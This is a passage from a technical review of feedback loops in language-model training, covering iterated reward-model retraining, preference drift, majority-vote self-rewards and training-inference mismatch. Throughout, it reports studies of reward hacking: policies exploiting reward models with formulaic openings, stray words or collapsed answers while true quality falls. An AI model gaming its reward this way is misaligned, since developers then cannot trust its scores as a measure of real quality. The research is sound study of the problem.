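2. The team trained a new reward model on the comparisons, always starting from the same base model. Most reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million.
3. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

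The team evaluated the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

The KL weight was only 0.0001, equivalent to β = 10,000, so the number of steps limited the policy's movement more than the penalty did. This made overoptimisation easy to produce. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from its starting point. Answers had at most 256 tokens, so at 200 nats their tokens were, on geometric average, at least 2.2 times as likely as under the starting policy.

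**Carrying over comparisons.** The team trained the reward model on the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. When the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round, all three options kept the gold score positive in the fourth round, even at high divergence. Using all comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats of divergence, and already led in the second round.

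The reward models trained only on the newest comparisons provide the clearest evidence that fresh data help. They used no more comparisons than the first-round model, so the improvement must come from which answers the gold model compared. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons is harder to interpret because the final reward model then had four times as much data. A control with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers would have separated the effect of quantity from that of freshness.

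**Combining reward models.** The policy could train on the newest reward model, on the mean or minimum of all the models' scores, or on a single model made by averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, the combinations were little better than the newest model alone. With the larger ones, the mean and the minimum improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from pooling all comparisons.

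Each round of policy training could start from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's final policy, or from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights.

| Starting point for the next round | Average gold score over the rounds | Recovery from early damage |
|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned model | improved every round, by less each time | discards the damaged policy |
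| Interpolated weights | improved steadily but stayed lower | some seeds, but not badly overoptimised ones |
| Last round's final policy | fell again in round 2; no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 | none on average |

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to a loss of entropy, which matches the example where C's share reaches 99.9%. Restarting each round from the original model avoids this failure but limits how far the policy can improve.

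For most methods, gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. With pooled comparisons and a fresh start each round, the average learned and gold scores moved closer together. But the mismatch between the full distributions of these scores still grew at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first. Later reward models therefore still misjudged answers far from their training data.

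When each round restarts from the original model, these curves show diminishing returns. If good and bad rounds alternated, as in the example with C, the runs that used only the newest comparisons should have shown it most clearly. The paper reports no such pattern. It reports that the fourth round was the best for every method, which conflicts with its own account of the runs that continued from the last policy. Four rounds could reveal alternation from one round to the next, but they are too few to reveal a slower cycle or to establish that the loop had reached a fixed point.

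In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues define such a fixed point as a performatively stable reward model, one that stays the same when retrained on answers from the policy it produced. A known theorem guarantees convergence to this state if the training loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. The second condition generally fails here, because at such a low KL weight even a tiny change in the scores can greatly change the optimal policy. PPO stops well short of that optimum, which may be why the loop behaved better than the theorem could guarantee.

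### Simulated judges and real users

Human labellers get tired, disagree with each other and can have cyclic preferences. Their preferences may also change in response to the answers they read. The gold model has none of these problems, and each difference makes the simulated task easier than learning from people.

The gold model is also an imperfect reward model. If it shares a flaw with the smaller models, such as scoring confident answers too highly, a policy that exploits the flaw gets a high gold score and appears to have improved. The results show that small reward models can come to agree with a larger one on the answers that training produces, but they do not measure whether people would prefer those answers.

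*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. The team rebuilt its reward models from annotators' preferences and from predictions of user behaviour, then trained the next version with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In seven-day controlled tests with real users, seven of the eight publicly deployed versions increased engagement relative to the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

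Only one of the eight tests gave a weak result, so there is no sign of alternation. But engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, because people may also keep talking to a model that flatters them. The results also don't isolate the effect of retraining, because the team took other precautions against overoptimisation. They filtered out comparisons with large differences in length or emoji count, asked annotators to flag formulaic answers, and evaluated candidates with a second type of preference model that had not guided the reinforcement learning.

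### Training both models at once

Some methods update the reward model continuously during policy training instead of waiting for the end of a round. This can introduce a new source of oscillation. Let x be how much the policy uses an exploit and y how strongly the reward model penalises it, both measured from a balance point. A strong penalty reduces the exploit, and a common exploit strengthens the penalty:

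x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1 y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 x(t)

The growth factors are 1 ± 0.1i, with a magnitude of 1.005. x and y complete a cycle in about 63 steps, and their swings double in about 139. If each step also pulls x and y 1% of the way back towards balance, the magnitude falls to 0.995 and the swings halve in about 139 steps.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* combines KL and entropy penalties with optimistic gradient steps to handle the rotation that can arise when training competing networks. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which does not study language models, claims to rule out cycling because its duality gap provably decreases, but the argument covers only the average of the iterates, not the last one.

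Another concern is that the reward model may lag behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one reward update per policy step leaves the reward noisy and open to exploitation. It uses several updates per step, limits extreme rewards, and keeps a buffer of old examples. The buffer serves the same purpose as pooling comparisons across rounds.

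In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured both signals while training small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. Their reward model compares each solution with a reference answer. For each update to the reward model, a rule-based checker selects a correct solution and another language model rewrites it to make it wrong. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher.

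When the reward model stayed fixed, the Qwen policy discovered an exploit around step 120. Its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%. In the paper's main results, that accuracy is only 29.7%. The policy's average over five tests fell from about 55% before training to 29%. (The paper prints an average of 38.9%, but the five listed scores do not support it.)

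With joint training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy rose to 58.1%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7%, with fluctuations below 0.5%. Neither the reward nor the reward model's accuracy visibly oscillated.

The checker probably accounts for much of the result. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, so every update tied the reward model to a signal from outside the loop. The policy trained only on the checker's verdicts averaged 57.5%, almost as high as the jointly trained policy's 58.0%. The reward model was also evaluated on a fixed test, which could miss changes in how the model scored the policy's newest answers.

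No comparable checker exists for most preference data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* updates its reward model by contrasting the policy's own outputs, without new human labels. Both signals would look stable if the policy and reward model converged on a hidden form of exploitation, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns can happen when the two are trained together.

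### New exploits after retraining

Researchers cannot tell from scores alone whether a retrained reward model has the same weakness as before or a different one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, examined the exploits themselves. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and story writing, using reward models fitted to human preferences.

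On the counselling task, the learned reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on MindEval, an external benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. On the story-writing task, almost every story eventually included the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The team then retrained the counselling reward model against the exploits they had found. They paired high-scoring replies that showed none of the exploits with replies to the same prompt that showed at least one, which added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the policy again, the MindEval score still rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

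*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares this pattern to "whack-a-mole", in which each fix tends to be followed by gaming in some respect nobody was monitoring. The counselling result fits that description, but one set of exploits replacing another is an oscillation only if the old ones return. The result is also a limited test of iterated RLHF, because the new pairs came from automated judgments about known exploits instead of fresh comparisons by psychologists.

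Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training instead. Every five steps, a language model checks the policy's answers for suspicious patterns and can write a new penalty, which a second model applies to later answers. With these penalties and the original reward model, the MindEval score ended at 3.80, although it too had declined slightly from a peak of 3.92.

The method removes a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it, which could let an old exploit return, as C does in the example. Baldo and colleagues describe rare behaviours disappearing within a few steps and common ones persisting at low rates, but they don't describe any behaviour returning repeatedly. Tracking every known exploit through several rounds of reward-model retraining would directly test for alternation, but they retrained the reward model only once.

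## Preferences and rewards shaped by the model's own outputs

Retraining the reward model corrects errors about preferences that stay fixed. But training can also change the preferences or rewards it optimizes for. People who read a chatbot's answers every day may come to like its style. Some training methods derive the reward from the model's own answers, so the reward changes with every update.

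### When retraining converges on a moving target

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models whose use changes their future training data. A bank's credit model is an example, because applicants learn what improves their chances of approval and change their behaviour. In the theory, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the best model for those data, and repeats the process.

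*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states the condition under which this process converges to a single point from any start:

ε s / γ < 1

The three constants describe the users, the loss and the model:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- s, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. (The papers call it β.)
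- γ, the strong convexity, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters for fixed data.

If the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εs. This moves the best parameters by at most εs/γ. The growth factor is therefore at most εs/γ, and retraining is a contraction when this ratio is below 1.

For example, let θ be a chatbot's tone, from −1 (very formal) to +1 (very casual). A user with taste z has a loss of θ²/2 − zθ, so the best tone for that user is z. Both γ and s equal 1. If users' average taste becomes 0.75θ after they use the chatbot, then ε = 0.75. Repeated retraining from a very casual tone gives θ = 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, approaching a neutral tone of 0.

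This end point is stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. An optimal point has the lowest loss once users' reactions are included. In the example, that loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ². The neutral tone has a loss of 0, the worst possible result, while either extreme has a loss of −0.25. Each retraining is right for current tastes but does not account for how a more extreme tone would have created users who enjoyed it more.

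Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen even when every condition for convergence holds. In their example, as in this one, the stable point is the worst choice whenever ε is between γ/(2s) and γ/s. They also cite a bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between stable and optimal points, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Here L is 1, so the bound is 1.5, and the actual distance is 1. Optimality is a narrow standard, though, because the optimal chatbot succeeds by pushing its users' tastes to an extreme.

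Sensitivity measures how strongly users react, not in which direction. If users tired of whatever tone they encountered, their average taste might become −0.75θ. Retraining would then give 1, −0.75, 0.56, −0.42, a decaying oscillation with the same guarantee of convergence.

The theory applies to language models only loosely. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge without strong convexity, however small the sensitivity, and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, a KL penalty makes the loss strongly convex, and a larger KL weight strengthens the convexity. Developers also rarely train to the optimum in each round, and the convergence guarantee for a single gradient step per round has a stricter condition. In the example, it requires ε below 0.5 even for tiny steps, although the tone would converge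 for any ε below 1.

Training converges more easily when some of the data comes from a source that doesn't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when a share a of the data comes from such a source, the limit on the growth factor falls to (1 − a)εs/γ. In the example, with a sensitivity of 1.2, the tone's distance from the stable point would grow by 20% per round, but if half of the data came from outside, it would shrink by 40% per round. If the outside source changes over time independently of the model, the loop follows a moving stable point.

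### Users who come to like what they see

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users' tastes carry over from one round to the next. In each round, users pick one of K samples from the model. The developer trains the next model on these picks, possibly mixed with a fixed set of reference data, and users' tastes drift towards the new model's output.

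The model describes each item and the users' shared taste by lists of features. An item's reward is its match with the taste, from −1 to 1, and its chance of being the pick is proportional to exp(τ × reward). The choice sharpness τ plays the role of a reward scale. With two samples, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model. The two updates are

new policy = (1 − η) × reference data + η × users' picks

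new taste = (1 − d) × old taste + d × average features of the new policy

where η is the synthetic share of the training data and d is the speed at which tastes drift.

When all the data are synthetic (η = 1), any item can become a lasting outcome. If the model produces only cat pictures, users can only pick cat pictures, so the next model also produces only cat pictures. Users' tastes drift until they match cat pictures exactly. No item with different features can then have a higher reward, so a few dog pictures would lose most comparisons and disappear again. The same argument applies to any other item.

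In an example with two items, A and B, whose features are unrelated, the starting conditions determine which item wins. Users' initial tastes give A a reward 0.1 higher than B's. The table gives A's share when τ = 1, K is very large and tastes drift by 10% per round.

| Start | Round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, drifting tastes | 50% | 62% | 79% | 96% | 99.7% |
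| 10% A, drifting tastes | 10% | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% A, fixed tastes | 10% | 15% | 23% | 33% | 45% |

If users' tastes are fixed, A eventually takes over from any starting shares because users prefer it, which is ordinary collapse under consistent preferences. With drifting tastes, a model that mostly produces B reverses the users' preference within two rounds, and B takes over. Near an even split, both growth factors are positive and the larger is 1.2, so the shares move away from the even split without oscillating.

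Wei and colleagues prove this kind of lock-in only when the model starts close to it. In the example, their theorem requires one item to start with more than 87.5% of the output. They also note an exception for items with identical features. Users cannot tell these items apart, so any split between them can last, and the model then locks in to a set of features instead of a single item.

### How much reference data is enough

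Reference data limit the feedback because only the synthetic part of the training set depends on the previous state. If two loops start from different policies and tastes, each round carries over at most η times the difference in their picks. When η is small enough, the coupled loop is a contraction and has one equilibrium, whatever the starting policy or tastes.

The theorem that guarantees this has very strict conditions. The sensitivity of the picks to the policy is 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), or about 139 at τ = 1. Their sensitivity to tastes is 2τe^(4τ), or about 109 at τ = 1. At that value of τ, the synthetic share η must be below 1/139, or 0.72%, if tastes are fixed. If tastes drift, the condition is η(139 + 2 × 109) < 1, so the share must be below 0.28%.

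The stated constants can be halved, because the proof bounds twice the distance between two policies and the constants omit the division by two. Halving them raises the limits to 1.4% and 0.56%. The limits remain low because the proof assumes the most extreme rewards and the most sensitive policy at every step.

With fixed tastes and very large K, no such limit is needed for a single equilibrium, because Wei and colleagues' formula for that case has one solution at any synthetic share below 100%, provided the reference data contain every item. Drifting tastes do create a threshold, but it is much higher than the guaranteed limit. With the two items above and a reference split evenly between them, the balanced equilibrium is the only one until η reaches 1/(1 + τ/2), which is 67% at τ = 1. At a synthetic share of 80%, the loop instead settles at 81% of one item and 19% of the other, and which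 item ends up with the larger share depends on the starting point.

### Image generators with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They started with a trained image generator and simulated the users with a classifier that recognises the ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, the simulated users selected 5,000, and the team trained the generator for 1,000 steps on a mixture of selected and reference images. Each main run lasted 20 rounds, with τ = 5 and a taste drift of 1% per round.

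At τ = 5, the theorem requires a synthetic share below one part in ten billion. The smallest share in these experiments was 10%, about a billion times too large, so the theorem does not apply to any of them. The table compares the reported results for users who initially like airplanes with the equilibrium of the update rule when tastes stay fixed at their starting point.

| Synthetic share | Airplanes in the trained generator's output | Airplanes predicted by the update rule |
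|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 95% by round 20 | 100% |
| 80% | slightly less concentrated | 82% |
| 50% | about 50% | 55% |
| 20% | below 50%, other classes above 8% | 28% |
| 10% | close to an even share | 19% |

With synthetic data alone, users who initially liked cats led the generator to produce mostly cats. With 90% reference data, both kinds of users led to a nearly even mix of classes. Wei and colleagues take this as consistent with a single equilibrium, but the large share of reference data explains most of it. If 90% of the training images are spread evenly over ten classes, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the data, whatever the users select.

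The tastes also had too little time to converge. At a drift of 1% per round, 82% of the initial taste remains after 20 rounds. Two runs with similar output but different starting tastes therefore ended with very different tastes, so they cannot have reached a common equilibrium of model and users. When the team raised the drift to 30% per round with synthetic data alone, lock-in took longer but still occurred.

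The update rule predicts the final mix of the generator's outputs better than the speed of change. The generator changed much more slowly than the rule predicts. With synthetic data alone, the predicted share of airplanes rises from 10% to 94% in one round at τ = 5 and in five rounds at τ = 1. In the experiments, the share took up to 20 rounds to pass 95% at τ = 5 and stayed close to its initial level at τ = 1. The thousand training steps in each round probably moved the generator only part of the way to its target.

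Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news texts in four categories, and report that these results also support the theory. All the users in these experiments were simulated. The paper cites evidence that biased writing assistants shift people's opinions, but doesn't estimate how quickly real tastes drift or establish whether they always drift towards what people see.

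The composition of the reference data matters as well as the amount. To keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8% each at low cost, the team chose a reference set with 24.3% of each and 2.6% automobiles. This allowed a synthetic share of 67%, and the four classes ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. A reference set split evenly across all classes, with a 50% synthetic share, cost slightly less but left all four below 8%. Reducing the synthetic share to 20% kept them above 8% but cost about 50% more than the chosen option. The chosen set contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it does not stop those classes from disappearing.

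### Rewards from the model's own majority answer

A model's own answers can also determine its reward. For each question, the trainer samples several answers, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. This requires no labels and often improves reasoning at first. Longer training leads to overoptimisation, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every question.

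*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that such training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. This is hard to explain by looking at each question separately, because majority voting on a single question makes the answer that is already most common more likely, whether it is right or wrong. Ding's explanation is that the model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its answers to others.

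Consider yes-or-no questions with three sampled answers each. If the chance of "yes" on a question is p, the average update pushes its log-odds by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is zero when the policy answers "yes" 50% of the time. It grows as the split becomes less even, peaks at 79% "yes" and, in the opposite direction, at 21%, then shrinks as the answer becomes nearly certain.

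A bias shared by several questions tends to grow when the model's answers are near 50/50 and shrink when they are lopsided. Suppose the model answers "yes" 60% of the time to one question and 40% of the time to another. The pushes on the two questions are equal and opposite, so they cancel in any parameter that both questions share, such as a general bias towards the word "yes". If sampling noise raises that bias slightly, moving the questions to 66% and 46%, the pushes become +0.071 and −0.019. Their sum is positive, so the bias grows further. If the questions had started at 90% and 10%, the same change in log-odds would have moved them to 92% and 12%. The pushes would then be +0.062 and −0.082, and the bias would shrink.

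Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Training makes each question more confident in its own favourite, which eventually stops the amplification. But in one pass through 1,000 questions, the parameters specific to a question receive one update, while the shared bias receives contributions from all 1,000. More questions give the bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

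N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared coupling, δ is the initial size of the shared bias, and G measures how undecided the answers are at the start. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 62% or 38%, the critical number was about 536. Well above this number, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, whereas well below it the most likely answer to each question stayed the same. When all initial probabilities were above 79% or below 21%, no answer flipped, even with thousands more questions and ten times as much training.

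Generalisation between questions can protect against collapse. If becoming more confident in its answer to one question also makes the model more confident in a different answer to another, all questions leave the undecided range sooner. In the simulations, when this effect was strong enough, no run collapsed at any training-set size.

### Collapse in small Transformers

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks trained briefly on correct labels, then on majority-vote rewards alone. Ding varied the number of training questions and the sampling temperature, which sets how uncertain the initial answers are, across 924 training runs. Ding counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training questions ended with the same answer.

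The table shows how many of 42 runs collapsed for two ordinary networks, combining seven training-set sizes from 16 to 1,024 questions.

| Initial accuracy | Low initial entropy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 89% | 17 | 35 | 38 |

Collapse also depended on training-set size. For the less accurate network at low entropy, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more.

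The clearest evidence for shared coupling comes from a modified network whose answer must flip when the two groups of digits swap places. This constraint cancels any general bias towards one answer. None of the network's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added back a sufficiently strong shared bias.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual results. Ding measured each network's coupling and confidence before the majority-vote training and used them in a simulation to predict whether the network would collapse. The simulation matched the majority outcome in 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and size, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. It did rank risk well, giving the collapsed run the higher risk in about 87% of pairs of one collapsed and one stable run. But it underestimated the risk overall, with an average predicted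 collapse probability of 46% when 71% of runs collapsed.

The theory's worst prediction was for the more accurate ordinary network at low entropy. G was 0.000, so the theory predicted almost no growth of a shared bias, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The coupling changed quickly during training in some of the modified networks, which explains part of the overall error, but it changed little in the ordinary networks. Ding suggests that other shared directions, or chance imbalances in small training sets, may explain the errors for ordinary networks, but did not test these explanations separately.

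A remedy based on the theory also had mixed results. Ding added a reward for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch. Without the reward, 7 of 8 runs of one network collapsed. With it at half strength or more, none of 24 did. Accuracy still fell to chance because the networks learned an arbitrary rule that divided the questions evenly but had nothing to do with the sums. Balanced output, like the even mix of image classes, therefore doesn't prove that the loop has preserved what it should.

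These experiments support shared coupling as a cause of collapse in small networks with two possible answers. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the match with He and colleagues' size threshold is suggestive rather than quantitative.

### A slowly moving teacher

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, tried to stabilise majority voting by adding a second model, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. After each update, the teacher's new weights are a weighted average that strongly favours its old weights, for instance 99% old weights and 1% the trained model's. Both models answer each question, and the majority answer among all their answers determines the rewards.

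The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter language model, on the MATH problems without their answers. The table shows accuracy on two tests.

| Model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary majority vote, best checkpoint | 79.2% | 38.3% |
| Ordinary majority vote, end of training | 47.5% | 28.5% |
| With teacher, end of training | 79.7% | 37.9% |
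| With teacher and entropy filter, end of training | 79.8% | 39.7% |

The entropy filter discards unusually confident answers before the vote. The paper appears to mislabel the row for the teacher alone as a second result for ordinary voting. If so, the teacher accounts for nearly all the gain in stability, since adding the filter changed the final MATH500 score very little. Using more samples per question without a teacher raised the best score but only delayed the collapse.

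The teacher supplies 8 of the 32 votes. If a question has two competing answers and the teacher always gives the right one, the wrong answer still wins once more than two thirds of the current model's samples give it. The teacher can therefore change the result only when the current model's samples are fairly evenly split. The teacher also follows the current model, so it picks up errors that last long enough.

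A simple linear model gives the likely size of the effect. Suppose a shared error grows by 10% per update when the current model supplies all the votes. If a quarter of the votes go to a teacher that moves 1% per update, the error still grows by about 7.8%. The slower growth might let the questions settle before the error becomes large. But the same votes also determine how quickly each question settles, so the teacher may slow both the settling and the error growth in Ding's race. Bai and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of questions. The teacher kept accuracy high to the end of their tested runs, but this does not prove stability.

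### Anchors and the direction of feedback

The loops differ in who provides the signal, how quickly it moves and what holds it in place:

| Loop | Source of the signal | Speed of change | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative prediction | people who respond to the deployed model | full response within a round | data that do not respond to the model |
| Drifting tastes | users who pick samples | 1% per round in the main image runs | reference data in every round |
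| Majority vote | the model being trained | every update | none, or a slowly moving teacher |

If users' tastes move 1% of the remaining distance toward a fixed target each round, and a teacher does the same each update, both need 69 steps to cover half the original distance. At one round per week, this takes more than a year for tastes, but only a small part of a single training run for the teacher. A developer who watches a loop for a few weeks could therefore see the teacher's full effect but almost none of the change in users' tastes.

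Reference data keep pulling the policy towards the same place, however long it has been elsewhere, while a teacher that follows the policy resists only fast changes, like a reference policy with α close to 1. Reference data can become outdated, though, like the old comparisons kept for a reward model.

Drifting tastes and majority votes both reinforce whatever the model already does, so they tend to produce lock-in rather than oscillation. Oscillation would occur if users in the two-item example grew tired of what they saw and their tastes drifted away from the model's output at 10% per round. With synthetic data alone, the even split would then be stable, and a small departure from it would die out in swings of about 28 rounds, each about a quarter the size of the last.

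## Abrupt failure of reinforcement-learning runs

A reinforcement-learning run can fail within a single round, whereas drifting preferences change a policy over many rounds. Reward rises for a few hundred optimiser steps, and a few hundred steps later the model solves fewer problems than before or writes nonsense. This happens even when a program checks every answer against a known solution, so cyclic preferences and flawed reward models cannot explain every case.

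### Two probabilities for the same token

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates answers quickly, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

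*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. After the words "The problem states", the inference engine's top choice was "that", while the training engine assigned a 56% probability to a colon followed by a line break. The two engines agreed closely on most other tokens in the sentence.

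The usual gradient formula assumes that the answers come from the same distribution that training adjusts. If they come from a slightly different one, the standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, which is the answer's probability under the training engine divided by its probability under the inference engine. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small gaps compound. If the training engine gave every token a probability 0.1% higher, an answer of 8,192 tokens would have a weight of 1.001^8192, or about 3,600.

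Real gaps go in both directions and partly cancel, but the weights still spread out. A single token's weight averages 1. If its standard deviation is σ and the tokens' weights are independent, the average squared weight of an answer with T tokens is (1 + σ²)^T. A batch of N weighted answers is then about as informative as N/(1 + σ²)^T equally weighted ones.

In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured σ over the same range of training steps in two kinds of model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The last column applies the formula to a batch of 2,048 answers of 8,192 tokens each, the batch size and maximum length in the mixture-of-experts experiment.

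| Model | σ | Equivalent number of equally weighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, early | 0.0106 | 817 |
| Dense, later | 0.0108 | 786 |
| Mixture of experts, early | 0.0142 | 394 |
| Mixture of experts, later | 0.0266 | 6 |

The exact correction becomes nearly useless before the token-level gap doubles. Weighting each token separately avoids this, but it corrects only for the choice of each token and ignores differences in the probability of reaching the text before it.

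*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests whether the mismatch causes failures by using VeXact, an inference engine built to match the training engine's token probabilities exactly. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM in training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. Both runs used REINFORCE, with a single update per batch of answers. The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Because the engine was the only planned difference, this is unusually direct evidence that the mismatch caused the degradation, although it comes from one pair of runs at this size.

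GRPO reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far each token's probability moves from its value under the policy that generated the batch. The trainer can recompute that old value with the training engine or take it from the inference engine's records. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that both options failed on Qwen3-1.7B. With recomputed values, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With recorded values, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward remained around 0.93, and further random seeds gave the same ranking. Someone who stopped the run with recomputed values at step 1,600 could have mistaken the fall and recovery for a decaying oscillation.

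Recorded values describe the sampling correctly, but the gradient still comes from the training engine, and an improvement there may not carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of a smaller test, 17.3% of tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one, compared with none when using VeXact.

The most successful repair capped the weight of each token and discarded answers whose accumulated mismatch was too large. It kept the reward close to that of the VeXact run.

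### Experts and rounding

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a small router network picks the few highest-scoring experts for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the input to every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary rounding accounts for the many small gaps between the engines, while differences in expert selection make very large gaps much more common.

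They separate the size of a gap from the model's confidence. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, the token's weight is exactly

p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

A gap of ε = 2 gives a token a weight of 1.06 when its probability p is 99% and 6.75 when p is 10%. A fixed cap on the weight therefore mainly affects low-probability tokens. With a cap of 2, a token with p = 10% reaches the limit at ε = 0.75, while one with p = 99% reaches it only at ε = 4.6.

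The researchers found that the distribution of ε hardly depended on the model's confidence, so they limit ε itself, which caps the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant. This method had the highest average score over five mathematics tests on all three mixture-of-experts models they trained. They also calculated that exact token weights would raise the upper bound on the gradient's variance more than twentyfold compared with no correction, so keeping the gradient usable requires accepting some bias.

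The engines synchronise their model weights at every step, so it is not obvious why the gap between them grows during training. Dong and colleagues argue that any rule that weights tokens unevenly adds an unintended term to the training objective, which pushes the model towards regions where the engines disagree more. They tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that applies its limits on change to whole answers instead of single tokens. The mismatch grew abnormally when they gave 20% more weight to tokens with probabilities below 10%, but not in the ordinary GSPO run or when they changed token weights at random, regardless of the tokens' probabilities.

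In GRPO, stricter limits on individual tokens also made the mismatch grow faster. The effect seems to depend on which tokens lose their influence. The amount of clipping cannot explain it, since token-level clipping affected well under 1% of tokens, while the corresponding ratio in GSPO started at 15%.

Changing the number format addresses the cause of the problem. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but stores few digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched both engines to FP16, which uses more of its 16 bits for digits, so the next number after 1 is 1.00098. They report more stable training and higher rewards with several algorithms and model families, including a mixture-of-experts model. If every gap shrank eightfold, as the rounding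 unit does, the early mixture-of-experts batch in the table would be equivalent to about 1,996 equally weighted answers instead of 394.

The number format made little difference to the quality of a fixed model's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. The damage during training thus comes from disagreement between the training and inference engines, not from poorer answers. In FP16, small gradients can round to zero unless the trainer temporarily multiplies them by a large factor. FP16 also makes it less likely, but still possible, that the two engines choose different experts. Routing replay addresses this more directly by making the training engine use the experts that the inference engine chose.

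### Correct answers that lose probability

Likelihood displacement occurs when preferred answers become less probable even as training widens their lead over rejected ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) traced it to the way language models represent similar answers.

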